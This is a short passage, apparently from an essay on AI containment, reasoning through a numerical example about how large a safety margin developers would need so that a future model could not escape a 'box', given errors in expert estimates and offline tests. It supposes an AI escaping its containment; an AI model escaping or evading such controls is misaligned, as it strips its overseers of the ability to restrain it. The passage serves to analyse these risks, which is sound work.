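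Developers could leave a safety margin, but it might have to be very large. Suppose experts estimate that an AI would need to score 70 on some scale of ability to escape a particular box, but their estimate could be 10 points too high. Offline tests might also understate a model's score by 10 points, and each new model might score up to 15 points higher than the last. To be sure the next model couldn't escape, the developers would have to stop once the current one scored 35 in offline tests. If the estimate of 70 was right, the developers would be giving up many useful systems that the box could have held, and they would have no safe way to find out.
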